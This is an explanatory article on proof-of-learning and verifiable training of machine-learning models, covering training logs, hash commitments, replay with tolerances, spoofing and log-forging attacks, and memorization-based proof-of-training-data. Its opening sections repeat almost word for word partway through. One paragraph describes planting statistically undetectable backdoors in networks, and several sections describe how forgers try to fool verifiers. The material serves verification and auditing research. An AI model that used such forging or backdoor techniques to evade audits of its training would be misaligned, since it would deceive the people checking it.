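# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training: what a certified training run does and does not establish

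## What it means to prove that a model was trained as claimed

Verifiable training methods let the trainer of a machine-learning model convince others that the training, or a later test of the model, went as described. Some use a detailed log, parts of which an outsider can re-run. Others attach a cryptographic proof to the computation, or rely on a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its first formal treatment, starting from the observation that once a model's final parameters are public, its trainer cannot prove that they came from a training process.

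### Training as a chain of steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each training step the program takes a small set of examples, called a batch, and measures how wrong the model's answers on them are (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. In the simple version that Jia and colleagues use, a step is

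Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ

where Wₜ stands for the weights before the step, gₜ for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η, the learning rate, for a small number that sets the length of the move. A toy model with a single weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48.

Most large training runs use an optimizer that keeps a state, such as a running average of earlier gradients, which must be passed from step to step along with the weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore describes a step as a function that takes the current weights, the current optimizer state and a batch of data, and returns the weights and optimizer state for the next step. Someone who has the starting weights and optimizer state, all the batches in order and the exact settings can in principle repeat every step and get the same model, apart from small numerical differences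 between machines. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at some point in the run.

### Why the finished weights do not show their history

Suppose the toy model's batch held two examples with gradients of 1 and 3, which average 2. Another batch, with gradients of 0 and 4, has the same average and also moves the weight to 0.48, so someone who sees only that weight can't tell which batch the program used.

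Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that real networks have the same problem. They considered a company that must remove a person's data from a model. The company could leave the model unchanged and produce a log in which other examples replace the person's at every step, chosen so that each update is nearly the same. They called this forging and concluded that one cannot prove data was removed by pointing to the resulting weights.

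Later work makes forged logs look much less practical. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors left by existing forgeries with the harmless differences that arise when someone re-runs an honest step. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who re-runs the step would notice them. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), suitable substitute batches are also extremely rare with realistic data. These findings help only a verifier who has a log, because someone with only the weights has no step to re-run.

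Inspecting the weights may not reveal tampering either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that makes the tampered model statistically almost indistinguishable from an honest one, even to someone who can read every weight.

A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is in practice to establish what a model was trained on. US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its model Kimi K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of American models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that AI experts objected to the lack of justification for the charge. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can examine it directly. Researchers who compared its outputs with the hidden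 reasoning of two American models found striking similarities on certain prompts, but according to *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* in The Indian Express, they said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". A trustworthy record of the training batches would have settled more of the question, but it would only have listed the texts, not established who or what wrote them.

### Provers, verifiers and commitments

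The prover makes a claim about a computation, and the verifier checks it. A certificate is any evidence the prover attaches to a run so that others can check it.

Most schemes begin with a commitment, because a prover who could rewrite the record after hearing the verifier's questions could satisfy almost any of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. The prover cannot change the data afterwards, but can later reveal chosen parts and show that they match the fingerprint. The simplest tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, with no known practical way to find two files that produce the same string. A laboratory might publish the hash of a checkpoint on Monday and hand over the checkpoint on Friday. The verifier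 then recomputes the hash, and if the laboratory has changed even one weight, the strings differ. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the basic certificate is a list of such hashes, one for each recorded checkpoint, and the prover supplies the weights only for the checkpoints the verifier asks to see.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the prover could commit to its settings and batches before training starts. The timing matters because the final weights do not exist yet, so the prover cannot work backwards from them to a false history. The commitment does not prove that the record is true, since an invented record can be hashed too.

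A hash chain extends the idea to a sequence of records. Each new hash covers the new record together with the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

If a laboratory has three records and publishes only h₃, it can't later change the first record without detection, because the change would alter h₁, which would alter h₂, which would alter h₃. Liu and Sharma's certificate uses a chain of this kind, with a signature on every link. Each record holds fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after one step, so the verifier can check that the state after step 7 is the state before step 8. The verifier still has to re-run step 7 or obtain a proof to find out whether that step followed the declared training procedure.

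A good checking procedure is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover passes. A procedure lacks completeness if it requires a re-run step to match the record to the last bit, because an honest laboratory that trained on a different graphics processor, which adds numbers in another order and so rounds them differently, would fail. Soundness means that a dishonest prover fails with high probability. If a record of 1,000 steps contains one false step and the verifier re-runs 100 steps at random, the false step escapes detection nine times out of ten, so the procedure has poor soundness against a single forgery. When the verifier allows a tolerance, widening it improves completeness but weakens soundness, because forged steps can also pass more easily.

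Liu and Sharma state both properties as theorems. A record that contains the final weights and has no invalid steps passes with probability 1. A record with at least k invalid steps passes with a probability bounded by a value that depends on k and the protocol's settings. A step is invalid here only if it does not match the training function the prover declared, so faithfully executing a badly chosen training function produces a record with no invalid steps.

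### Five claims between a computation and a conclusion

Suppose a laboratory claims that its training method A beats method B. It ran each method once to train a 1-billion-parameter model. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model trained with A scored 61.2% and the one trained with B scored 60.0%. A reader who accepts "A beats B" on this evidence accepts five claims, and a certificate for one of them does not establish the next.

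The *execution claim* is that these steps, from this starting point, produced these weights. Replay and cryptographic proof address it most directly. It can be true even when the *input claim*, that the laboratory used only the declared data, code and settings, is false. The starting point is usually the reason. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* gives the example of a prover who reports one long training run as several shorter ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended. If our laboratory shows only the last of these runs for method A, every step in the certificate replays correctly, but the certificate omits the test questions the laboratory fed the model earlier. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the chain begins with a fresh, random model. Liu and Sharma assume a verifier who has the full initial state.

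Researchers disagree somewhat about how far anyone can establish the input claim that a model was trained only on the stated data. Thudi and colleagues held that even a complete training trajectory cannot formally prove the absence of particular examples, because of forging. Liu and Sharma offer checks for such absence, at least when the verifier can also see the training data. The two positions seem to me compatible if Thudi and colleagues are read as considering a trainer who can compose a log after the fact, since Liu and Sharma commit each batch to the chain as training proceeds.

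## What it means to prove that a model was trained as claimed

Verifiable training methods let someone who has trained a machine-learning model convince others that the training, or a later test of the model, went as described. Some methods use a detailed log, parts of which an outsider can re-run. Others attach a cryptographic proof to the computation, or rely on a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues formalized the problem in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They observed that once a model's final parameters are public, the party that trained it has no way to prove that they came from training.

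### Training as a chain of steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each training step the program takes a small set of examples, called a batch, and measures how wrong the model's answers on them are (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. In the simple version that Jia and colleagues use, a step is

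Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ

where Wₜ stands for the weights before the step, gₜ for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η, the learning rate, for a small number that sets the length of the move. A toy model with a single weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48.

Most large training runs use an optimizer with some memory, such as a running average of earlier gradients, so each step depends on this optimizer state as well as the weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore describes a step as a function that takes the current weights, the current optimizer state and a batch of data, and returns the weights and optimizer state for the next step. Someone who has the starting weights and optimizer state, all the batches in order and the exact settings could in principle repeat the run and get the same model, apart from small numerical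 differences between machines. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at some point in the run.

### Why the finished weights do not show their history

Suppose the toy model's batch held two examples with gradients of 1 and 3, which average 2. Another batch, with gradients of 0 and 4, has the same average and also moves the weight to 0.48, so nobody who sees only the new weight can tell which batch the program used.

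Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that real networks have the same problem. They considered a model owner who must remove a person's data from a model. The owner could leave the model unchanged and produce a log that replaces the person's examples with others chosen to make each update nearly the same. They call this forging, and they concluded that one cannot prove from the resulting weights that the data was removed.

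Later work makes forged logs look much less practical. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors that existing forgeries leave behind with the harmless differences that arise when someone re-runs an honest step. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who re-runs the step would notice them. According to the analysis in *The Measure of Deception* (2025), suitable substitute batches are also extremely rare under realistic data. These findings help only a verifier who has a log to check, because someone who has only the weights has no step to re-run.

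Inspecting the weights may not reveal tampering either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the tampered model statistically close to an honestly trained one, even when every weight is visible.

A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish what a model was trained on. US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its model Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning by training it on the outputs of American models. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI experts objected to the lack of justification for the charge. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can examine it directly. Researchers found striking similarities between its outputs and the hidden reasoning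 of two American models on certain prompts, but they added that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* in The Indian Express. A trustworthy record of the training batches would have settled more of the question, though it would not have established who or what wrote the texts in them.

### Provers, verifiers and commitments

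The prover makes a claim about a computation, and the verifier checks that claim. A certificate is any evidence the prover attaches to a run so that others can check it.

Most schemes begin with a commitment, which stops the prover from rewriting the record after hearing the verifier's questions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint, so that the prover cannot change the data afterwards but can later reveal chosen parts and show that they match. The simplest tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, with no practical way known to find two files that give the same string. A laboratory might publish the hash of a checkpoint on Monday and hand over the checkpoint on Friday. The verifier then recomputes the hash, which will differ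 from the published one if the laboratory has changed even one weight. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the basic certificate is a list of such hashes, one for each recorded checkpoint, and the prover supplies the weights only where the verifier asks for them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the prover commit to its settings and batches at the start of training. The final weights do not exist at that point, so the prover cannot work backwards from them to a convenient false history. The commitment does not prove that the record is true, because a prover can also hash an invented one.

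A hash chain extends the idea to a sequence of records. Each new hash covers the new record together with the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

If a laboratory has three records and publishes only the last hash, h₃, it can no longer change record 1 undetected, because the change would alter h₁, which would alter h₂, which would alter h₃. Liu and Sharma build their certificate on a signed chain of this kind. Each record holds fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after one step, plus a fingerprint of the batch, so the verifier can check that the state after step 7 is the state before step 8. Someone still has to re-run step 7, or prove that it was computed correctly, to establish that it followed the declared training procedure.

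The quality of a checking procedure depends on its completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover passes. A procedure that requires a re-run step to match the record to the last bit lacks completeness, because it can fail an honest laboratory that trained on a different graphics processor, which adds numbers in another order and so rounds them differently. Soundness means that a dishonest prover fails with high probability. If a record of 1,000 steps contains one false step and the verifier re-runs 100 steps at random, the false step escapes detection nine times out of ten, so the procedure has poor soundness against a single forgery. Where the verifier allows a tolerance, widening it makes honest provers more likely to pass but also makes forgery easier.

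Liu and Sharma state both properties as theorems. A record that contains the final weights and has no invalid steps passes with probability 1. The probability that a record with at least k invalid steps passes has an upper bound that depends on k and the protocol's settings. A step is invalid only if it does not match the training function the prover declared, so faithfully executing a badly chosen function produces a record with no invalid steps.

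### Five claims between a computation and a conclusion

Suppose a laboratory claims that its training method A beats method B. It trained one 1-billion-parameter model with each method, in a single run each. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model trained with A scored 61.2% and the model trained with B scored 60.0%. A reader who accepts "A beats B" on this evidence accepts five claims, and a certificate for one of them does not establish the next.

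The *execution claim* is that these steps, from this starting point, produced these weights. It can be true while the *input claim*, that the laboratory used only the declared data, code and settings, is false. For example, the laboratory could hide earlier training in the starting point. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a prover who reports one long training run as several shorter ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended. If the laboratory shows only the last of these runs for method A, every step in the certificate replays correctly, but the certificate omits the test questions the model was trained on earlier. A verifier therefore needs evidence that training began from a fresh, random model. Liu and Sharma assume the verifier has the full initial state.

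Researchers disagree somewhat about how far anyone can establish the "only" in the input claim. Thudi and colleagues held that, because of forging, no one can formally prove that particular examples were absent, even given a training trajectory. Liu and Sharma offer checks of absence, at least where the verifier can also see the training data. These positions may be closer than they look, because Thudi and colleagues consider a trainer who composes a false log after the fact, whereas Liu and Sharma's system commits each batch to the chain during training.

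The *measurement claim*, that a particular model obtained a particular score when tested in a particular way, can be false even if both models were trained exactly as declared. The laboratory might have tested a different checkpoint from the one it certified, dropped some inconvenient questions, or marked half-right answers as correct for A only. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists a related open question, how to verify that the model version an auditor examined is the version a company deployed.

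The *reporting claim* is that the runs shown fairly represent all the runs the laboratory made. This claim can be false even if both scores are genuine. If the laboratory trained eight models with A and published only the best, the certificate for that model would be valid but would contain nothing about the other seven.

Even if the laboratory discloses everything, the *research claim* that A is the better method may be wrong. The two models' scores differ by twelve questions, which could be due to chance, and the laboratory may have picked a learning rate that suits A and hampers B. Conversely, A may be better even if the laboratory forged its log, so a failed certificate removes the evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false.

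Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make a similar distinction for trusted computing in general. Their example is a program that should stop a car at stop signs. A certificate can give assurance that a certain output came from running this program on this input, but not that the program does what the driver wanted or that the data is correct. For example, a system can prove that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but the report may still be wrong. This kind of certificate suits the execution and measurement claims fairly well, since each concerns a specific program and its inputs. But the reporting claim is about runs that may have no certificate, and the research claim extends to models that nobody has trained yet.

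### Who wants a certificate

Jia and colleagues describe two uses. The first is in ownership disputes, where a model has leaked or been stolen, two parties claim it, and the real owner wants to show a court or similar body the work that produced it. The second is in outsourced training, where a model's owner spreads the computation over many workers and some return wrong updates, through hardware failure or malice. Xia and colleagues add a third use, for customers of fine-tuning services, which adapt an existing model to a customer's data and could quietly skip some of it. An ownership dispute depends mainly on the execution claim. A fine-tuning customer also needs the input claim, but has the advantage of knowing what the data should be.

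Regulators usually care most about the input claim. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses the risk that a prover has trained on data that break the verifier's rules and wants to hide this. Reuel and colleagues note that inspecting the declared dataset is not enough, because the developer may have trained on another one. They distinguish verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim about a model, from assessment, which tries to discover what went into it. Governments might also want to verify that other countries follow international rules, and in that case the two sides have little reason to trust each other.

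Liu and Sharma write for readers of research papers. A reader who doubts a result has to repeat an expensive training run, and Liu and Sharma put this year's submissions to ICLR alone at 60,000. They want to move the burden of proof to the trainer, and have opened a public leaderboard for certified runs. Of all these users, readers need the most from a certificate, because they want to know whether the research claim is true. Certifying the training data can rule out that a model scored well because it had already seen the test questions. It does much less to address runs that the trainer didn't report.

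### Three routes to a certificate

The most direct check is to repeat the entire training run and compare the final weights, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* treats as the brute-force solution. This takes the verifier about as much compute as the original training took the prover. The main alternatives require less compute from the verifier and differ in what the verifier must trust.

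| Route | What the verifier does | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logs | Re-runs some of the recorded steps | That the sample is large enough to catch false steps, and the tolerance too narrow to hide them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Checks a short proof that a precisely stated computation holds, without seeing its private inputs | The cryptographic assumptions, and that the stated computation is the one that matters |
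| Trusted hardware | Checks a signed statement from a protected part of the processor | The chip's vendor and the security of the protected part |

Xia and colleagues describe replay as needing little computation but giving only statistical assurance. Trusted hardware is fast but requires trust in the chip vendor. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, and anyone can check them, but proving one fine-tuning step can take about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In replicated execution, several providers run the same job and a referee settles disagreements, which works as long as at least one provider is honest.

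Actual systems combine these routes. Liu and Sharma use a hash chain with occasional replay, and their practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and produces the signatures. They assume that the trainer cannot forge this program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without breaking the record. They call this an engineering assumption, and a verifier who accepts the certificate must also rely on it.

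## Logging a training run: how proof-of-learning works

In proof-of-learning, a scheme designed by Jia and colleagues, the trainer keeps a log while the model trains, and a verifier later re-runs parts of the training. Apart from the record-keeping, the training is unchanged. The scheme is meant to stop someone who has obtained a finished model from passing as its trainer without paying for the training. A laboratory that lies about its own training run is harder to defend against.

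### What the log holds

The log has four parts:

- the model's weights after every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval
- the index numbers of the examples in each batch, in the order the program used them
- a hash of each batch's contents
- the settings, such as the learning rate at each step, the optimizer, the loss function and the model's architecture

The training program writes the log as it runs. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the dataset), it randomly divides the examples into batches. At each step it logs the batch's index numbers, hash and settings, and at every k-th step it also logs a copy of the weights. When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have published it first.

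The hashes let the prover keep the dataset private until somebody disputes the model. The prover then hands over only the batches the verifier wants to re-run, and the hashes prevent a dishonest prover from making up data to fit a false log. But verification can still reveal much of the dataset. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier who replays one step in each of 200 epochs of 390 steps needs on average about 40% of the dataset. If each replay covers 39 steps, the verifier needs practically all of it.

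The original log records weights but not optimizer state, so it suits only optimizers that have no state. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later replay scheme for outsourced training, the trainer also saves the optimizer state at each checkpoint.

### Replaying an interval

To check one interval, the verifier loads the saved weights Wₜ, runs the next k steps with the logged batches and settings, and arrives at a new version of the next checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ. The interval passes if

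d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between individual weights. In the toy model of the previous section, which moved from 0.50 to 0.48, a replay that gives 0.4803 would pass with a tolerance of 0.001. If the log claimed a move to 0.45, it would fail.

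*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) defines a valid log as one that meets this condition at every recorded state, so a verifier who replays only some intervals has partial evidence of validity. A pass also leaves room for error within the interval. Thudi and colleagues point out that a distance reduces a very long list of weights to one number, so many different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance of the same replay.

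To save compute, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and replays only the Q largest moves in each epoch. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, because large ones overshoot, while a forger who splices together two unrelated pieces of training leaves a large jump where they meet. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also uses signals in the log to decide what to replay, and cites this rule as a direct precedent.

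A forger who knows the selection rule can plan around it. Jia and colleagues note that a forger could take Q genuine steps per epoch with a huge learning rate, so that the false jump is no longer among the Q largest. They suggest raising Q, adding some random checks, or measuring the model's accuracy during training, since such large steps would probably reduce it.

### Setting the tolerance and checking the start

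The tolerance has to lie between two measured quantities:

largest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

The reproduction error is the distance between a recorded checkpoint and an honest replay of it. The reference distance is the distance between two models trained with the same architecture and dataset but different random initial weights and batch order. Honest provers fail verification if δ is below the reproduction error, and an unrelated model could pass for the recorded one if δ is near the reference distance.

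Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, set a stricter upper limit, with δ far below the reference distance. They also insist that the verifier choose the checkpoint interval. Noise builds up over a long interval, so a prover who chose a long one would also get a loose tolerance.

A thief could also lie about where the run began by training a stolen model for a few more steps, logging those steps accurately, and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. Standard initialization methods draw each layer's weights from a known distribution, usually normal or uniform, and the prover must name a method from a public list. The verifier then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure how far each layer's starting weights depart from the distribution for that method. If the departure in any layer is too large to attribute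 to chance, the verifier rejects the log.

Fine-tuned models fail this test even when the prover is honest, because they start from another model's weights. Their provers must also supply the log for that earlier model, and for any model before it, back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The probability that an honest prover passes the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for each log, so if each of five logs has a 95% chance of passing, all five pass only 77% of the time.

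### What the experiments measured

Jia and colleagues tried the scheme on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images. They trained both models for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images, or 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 in all. They report the reproduction error as a fraction of the reference distance, so an error of 1 means the replay ended as far from the recorded weights as an independently trained model would.

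For ResNet-20, replaying single steps gave an error of about 0.001, but replaying the whole run gave 0.955 in ℓ2 distance, even with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. The repeat had drifted almost as far from the original as an independent model. Jia and colleagues also show theoretically that if each step adds a little independent noise, the entropy of the run, which measures how widely its possible paths spread, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier therefore restarts from a recorded checkpoint each time instead of comparing only the two end points. A deterministic software mode reduced the full-run error for ResNet-20 to 0.569, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help ResNet-50.

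The test of the starting weights was sensitive. At a significance level of 0.01, it rejected ResNet-20's weights after 7 training steps on average and ResNet-50's after one step, when both models were still close to random guessing.

The reproduction error stayed well below 1 even with one checkpoint per epoch. Many trainers already save that many, so Jia and colleagues conclude that a log may need no extra storage. But saving checkpoints this rarely means much more computation for the verifier. The verifier replays Q × k steps per epoch, so when one interval spans the whole epoch, even Q = 1 means repeating the entire run. The table below shows this trade-off for ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, at four bytes per weight.

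| Checkpoint interval | Checkpoints in the log | Storage | Share of the training replayed when Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | about 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 39 steps | 2,000 | about 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | about 0.2 GB | 100% |

Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving the weights at half precision, with little added error. But ResNet-20 is tiny, and for a model with 1 billion parameters, 2,000 half-precision checkpoints would take 4 TB, excluding optimizer state.

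Hashes alone can't replace the saved weights, because the verifier's replay differs slightly from the record and would have a completely different hash. But they can shorten how long the prover has to keep the weights. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to all of an epoch's checkpoints with a single hash and then keeps only the segments drawn for checking, so storage never exceeds one epoch's worth. Su and colleagues save space by storing checkpoints less often. They compare gradients, whereas Jia and colleagues compare weights. On a Qwen3 language model, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded.

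### Why a false log should cost as much as training

A spoof, in the original definition, is a log that passes verification but took less computation to make than honest training. Jia and colleagues assume that the forger has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the full dataset. The forger doesn't have the starting weights, the batch order or the random seeds. They consider four types of spoof:

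| Type | What the forger tries to produce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the owner's log | Noise makes the chance of hitting the same path practically zero |
| Stochastic | A different but valid log that ends in the same weights | Working backwards costs at least as much as training |
| Structurally correct | An invalid log that passes anyway | The false steps are large, so the verifier replays them |
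| Distillation-based | A valid log for a modified copy that performs equally well | The copy's starting weights don't look random and have no log |

The core of the argument concerns a forger who works backwards from the final weights. To find the state before the last step, the forger has to solve

Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = Wₜ

for Wₜ₋₁, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, and for a deep network nobody knows a formula for the solution. The forger has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess, and try again. Each guess costs about as much as one training step, so undoing a step costs at least as much as taking it.

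Jia and colleagues tested whether a forger could save work by taking fewer and larger backward steps. On LeNet5, a small network for recognizing digits, the errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. Inverting 50 steps of ResNet-20 produced a log with a reproduction error of 0.048, far above the 0.001 of single steps in an honest run, and its initial weights failed the randomness test.

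The forger can also work forwards. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a "stolen" model for an epoch, trained another model briefly from a random start, and joined the two logs. The jump at the join was about as large as the reference distance. A verifier who replays the largest step of each epoch would catch it, but one who replays the same number of steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. A forger could instead add a term to the loss that pulls the new weights towards the stolen ones. That fails too, because the verifier replays the steps with the declared loss, without the added term.

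This is good evidence that the scheme resists the attacks Jia and colleagues tried, but they could not prove that no attack takes less computation, and they state the claim about working backwards as a conjecture. Others soon found attacks that do take less, first in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and then in the study by Fang and colleagues, whose methods work more widely.

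The definition of a spoof also excludes a prover who is willing to do as much computation as honest training would take. A laboratory that trained on the test questions and wants to conceal it isn't trying to save computation. It also knows its own seeds and batch order, which Jia and colleagues assume the forger doesn't know.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this second opponent in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In proof-of-training-data, the prover must convince the verifier that a model came from a particular dataset, and the check should withstand any computationally feasible attack, even one that requires a lot of compute. The verifier receives the dataset, code, settings and checkpoints, and must keep them confidential.

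The prover first has to give up control over the starting weights and the order of the data. The training program hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a number the prover picks, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the examples and r is the prover's number. A public random generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. If the prover later changes one character in one example, the seed and the whole data order change, so the recorded checkpoints no longer match the run. The prover also can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because that requires knowing the weights when the model trains on each example, and the prover has to settle the data before the starting weights exist.

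The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints came from training on the data in that order, preferably without replaying the whole run. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly memorizes the data it has just trained on. They define the memorization of an example as the average loss on held-out data minus the loss on that example. When the model trains on a segment of the data, memorization of that segment jumps to a peak at the next checkpoint and then fades. If the verifier samples 100 examples from a segment, and the order is random, 70 of them will show a larger jump than the median training example only about 4 times in 100,000. A result like this therefore means the declared order is very probably right.

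The same effect gives an upper limit on how much declared data the prover skipped. The verifier first finds the range that contains the 10% of held-out examples with the smallest jumps. Skipped data behaves like held-out data, so if the prover skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the segment's examples should fall in that range. Dividing the share found there by 10% gives the upper limit on the fraction skipped, subject to sampling error. A high value doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to replay.

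Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used the published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests use a 1% sample of the data and take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting replay.

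The tests detected logs that joined two runs, because the model's memory of earlier segments stopped at the join. They also detected forged checkpoints made by averaging two real ones, because these lacked the normal memory of the data. The upper limit on skipped data was tight for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models. It was loose for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, where the memory effect also weakened towards the end of training.

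Undeclared additions are a much bigger problem. The verifier can't measure the model's memory of a text without having the text, and in the experiments the memory test did not distinguish honest segments from padded ones. An unusually large movement of the weights revealed the additions, and replay confirmed them. The method worked when Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a GPT-2 segment. They warn that it would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that a prover could hide the extra movement by skipping some declared data or secretly lowering the learning rate.

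This is a serious gap for the comparison of methods A and B in the previous section. A thousand test questions of 100 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, or 0.02% of one GPT-2 segment, far below the smallest addition in those experiments. The verifier knows the questions and could in principle test whether the model memorized them, but a laboratory could train on paraphrases. Liu and Sharma criticize memory-based checks because evidence that the model saw the declared data doesn't rule out that it also saw other data, and because detection rates for additions are low. Su and colleagues also report that an attacker who adapts to the checks got past both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each.

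### What to fix before the run starts

Both schemes depend on choices made before the first training step. If the prover can revise those choices afterwards, a log that replays perfectly may establish very little.

| Fix in advance | What goes wrong if the prover leaves it free |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, or the rule that generates them | The run can begin from a stolen model, or from one that has already seen the test questions |
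| The random seed, and who chooses it | The prover can try many seeds and certify only the luckiest run |
| The dataset and its order | The prover can swap examples afterwards, or design data that steers the weights |
| The code, including the loss function and optimizer | The prover can declare an altered training procedure that makes a false log valid |
| The settings, including the learning-rate schedule and number of steps | The prover can disguise suspicious movements of the weights, or stop when the test score happens to peak |
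| The checkpoint interval and tolerance | The prover can ask for intervals so long that the tolerance has to admit false steps |

A customer who outsources training can set the terms of the run. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the customer publishes the initial model, data, training procedure, number of steps, checkpoint interval and tolerance before the provider begins. A laboratory that certifies its own experiment has no such customer, so someone else should hold a dated record of its commitments.

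Choi and colleagues let the prover choose the seed, r, so that the prover can run several experiments on the same data. But r has 32 bits, so the prover can choose from about 4.3 billion seeds for one dataset, all of which give legitimate logs. The verifier could supply r instead, but only after the prover has committed to the data. Otherwise, the prover could adjust the data until r produced an order that suited it.

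Kong and colleagues showed that logs can be forged when the trainer has not committed to the batches. They extended the forging method of Thudi and colleagues to remove chosen training examples from honest logs of small image classifiers. This produced logs valid by their criterion for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. A strict tolerance makes such forgery harder, but committing to the batches before training rules out swapping them afterwards.

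The prover must also make the commitment before seeing the audit data, which is used to test the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several schemes for certifying properties of models and found that most either don't state when the prover sees the audit data or assume that the prover's data or model is trustworthy. If the audit uses a public benchmark, the commitment can't come early enough because the prover already knows the questions.

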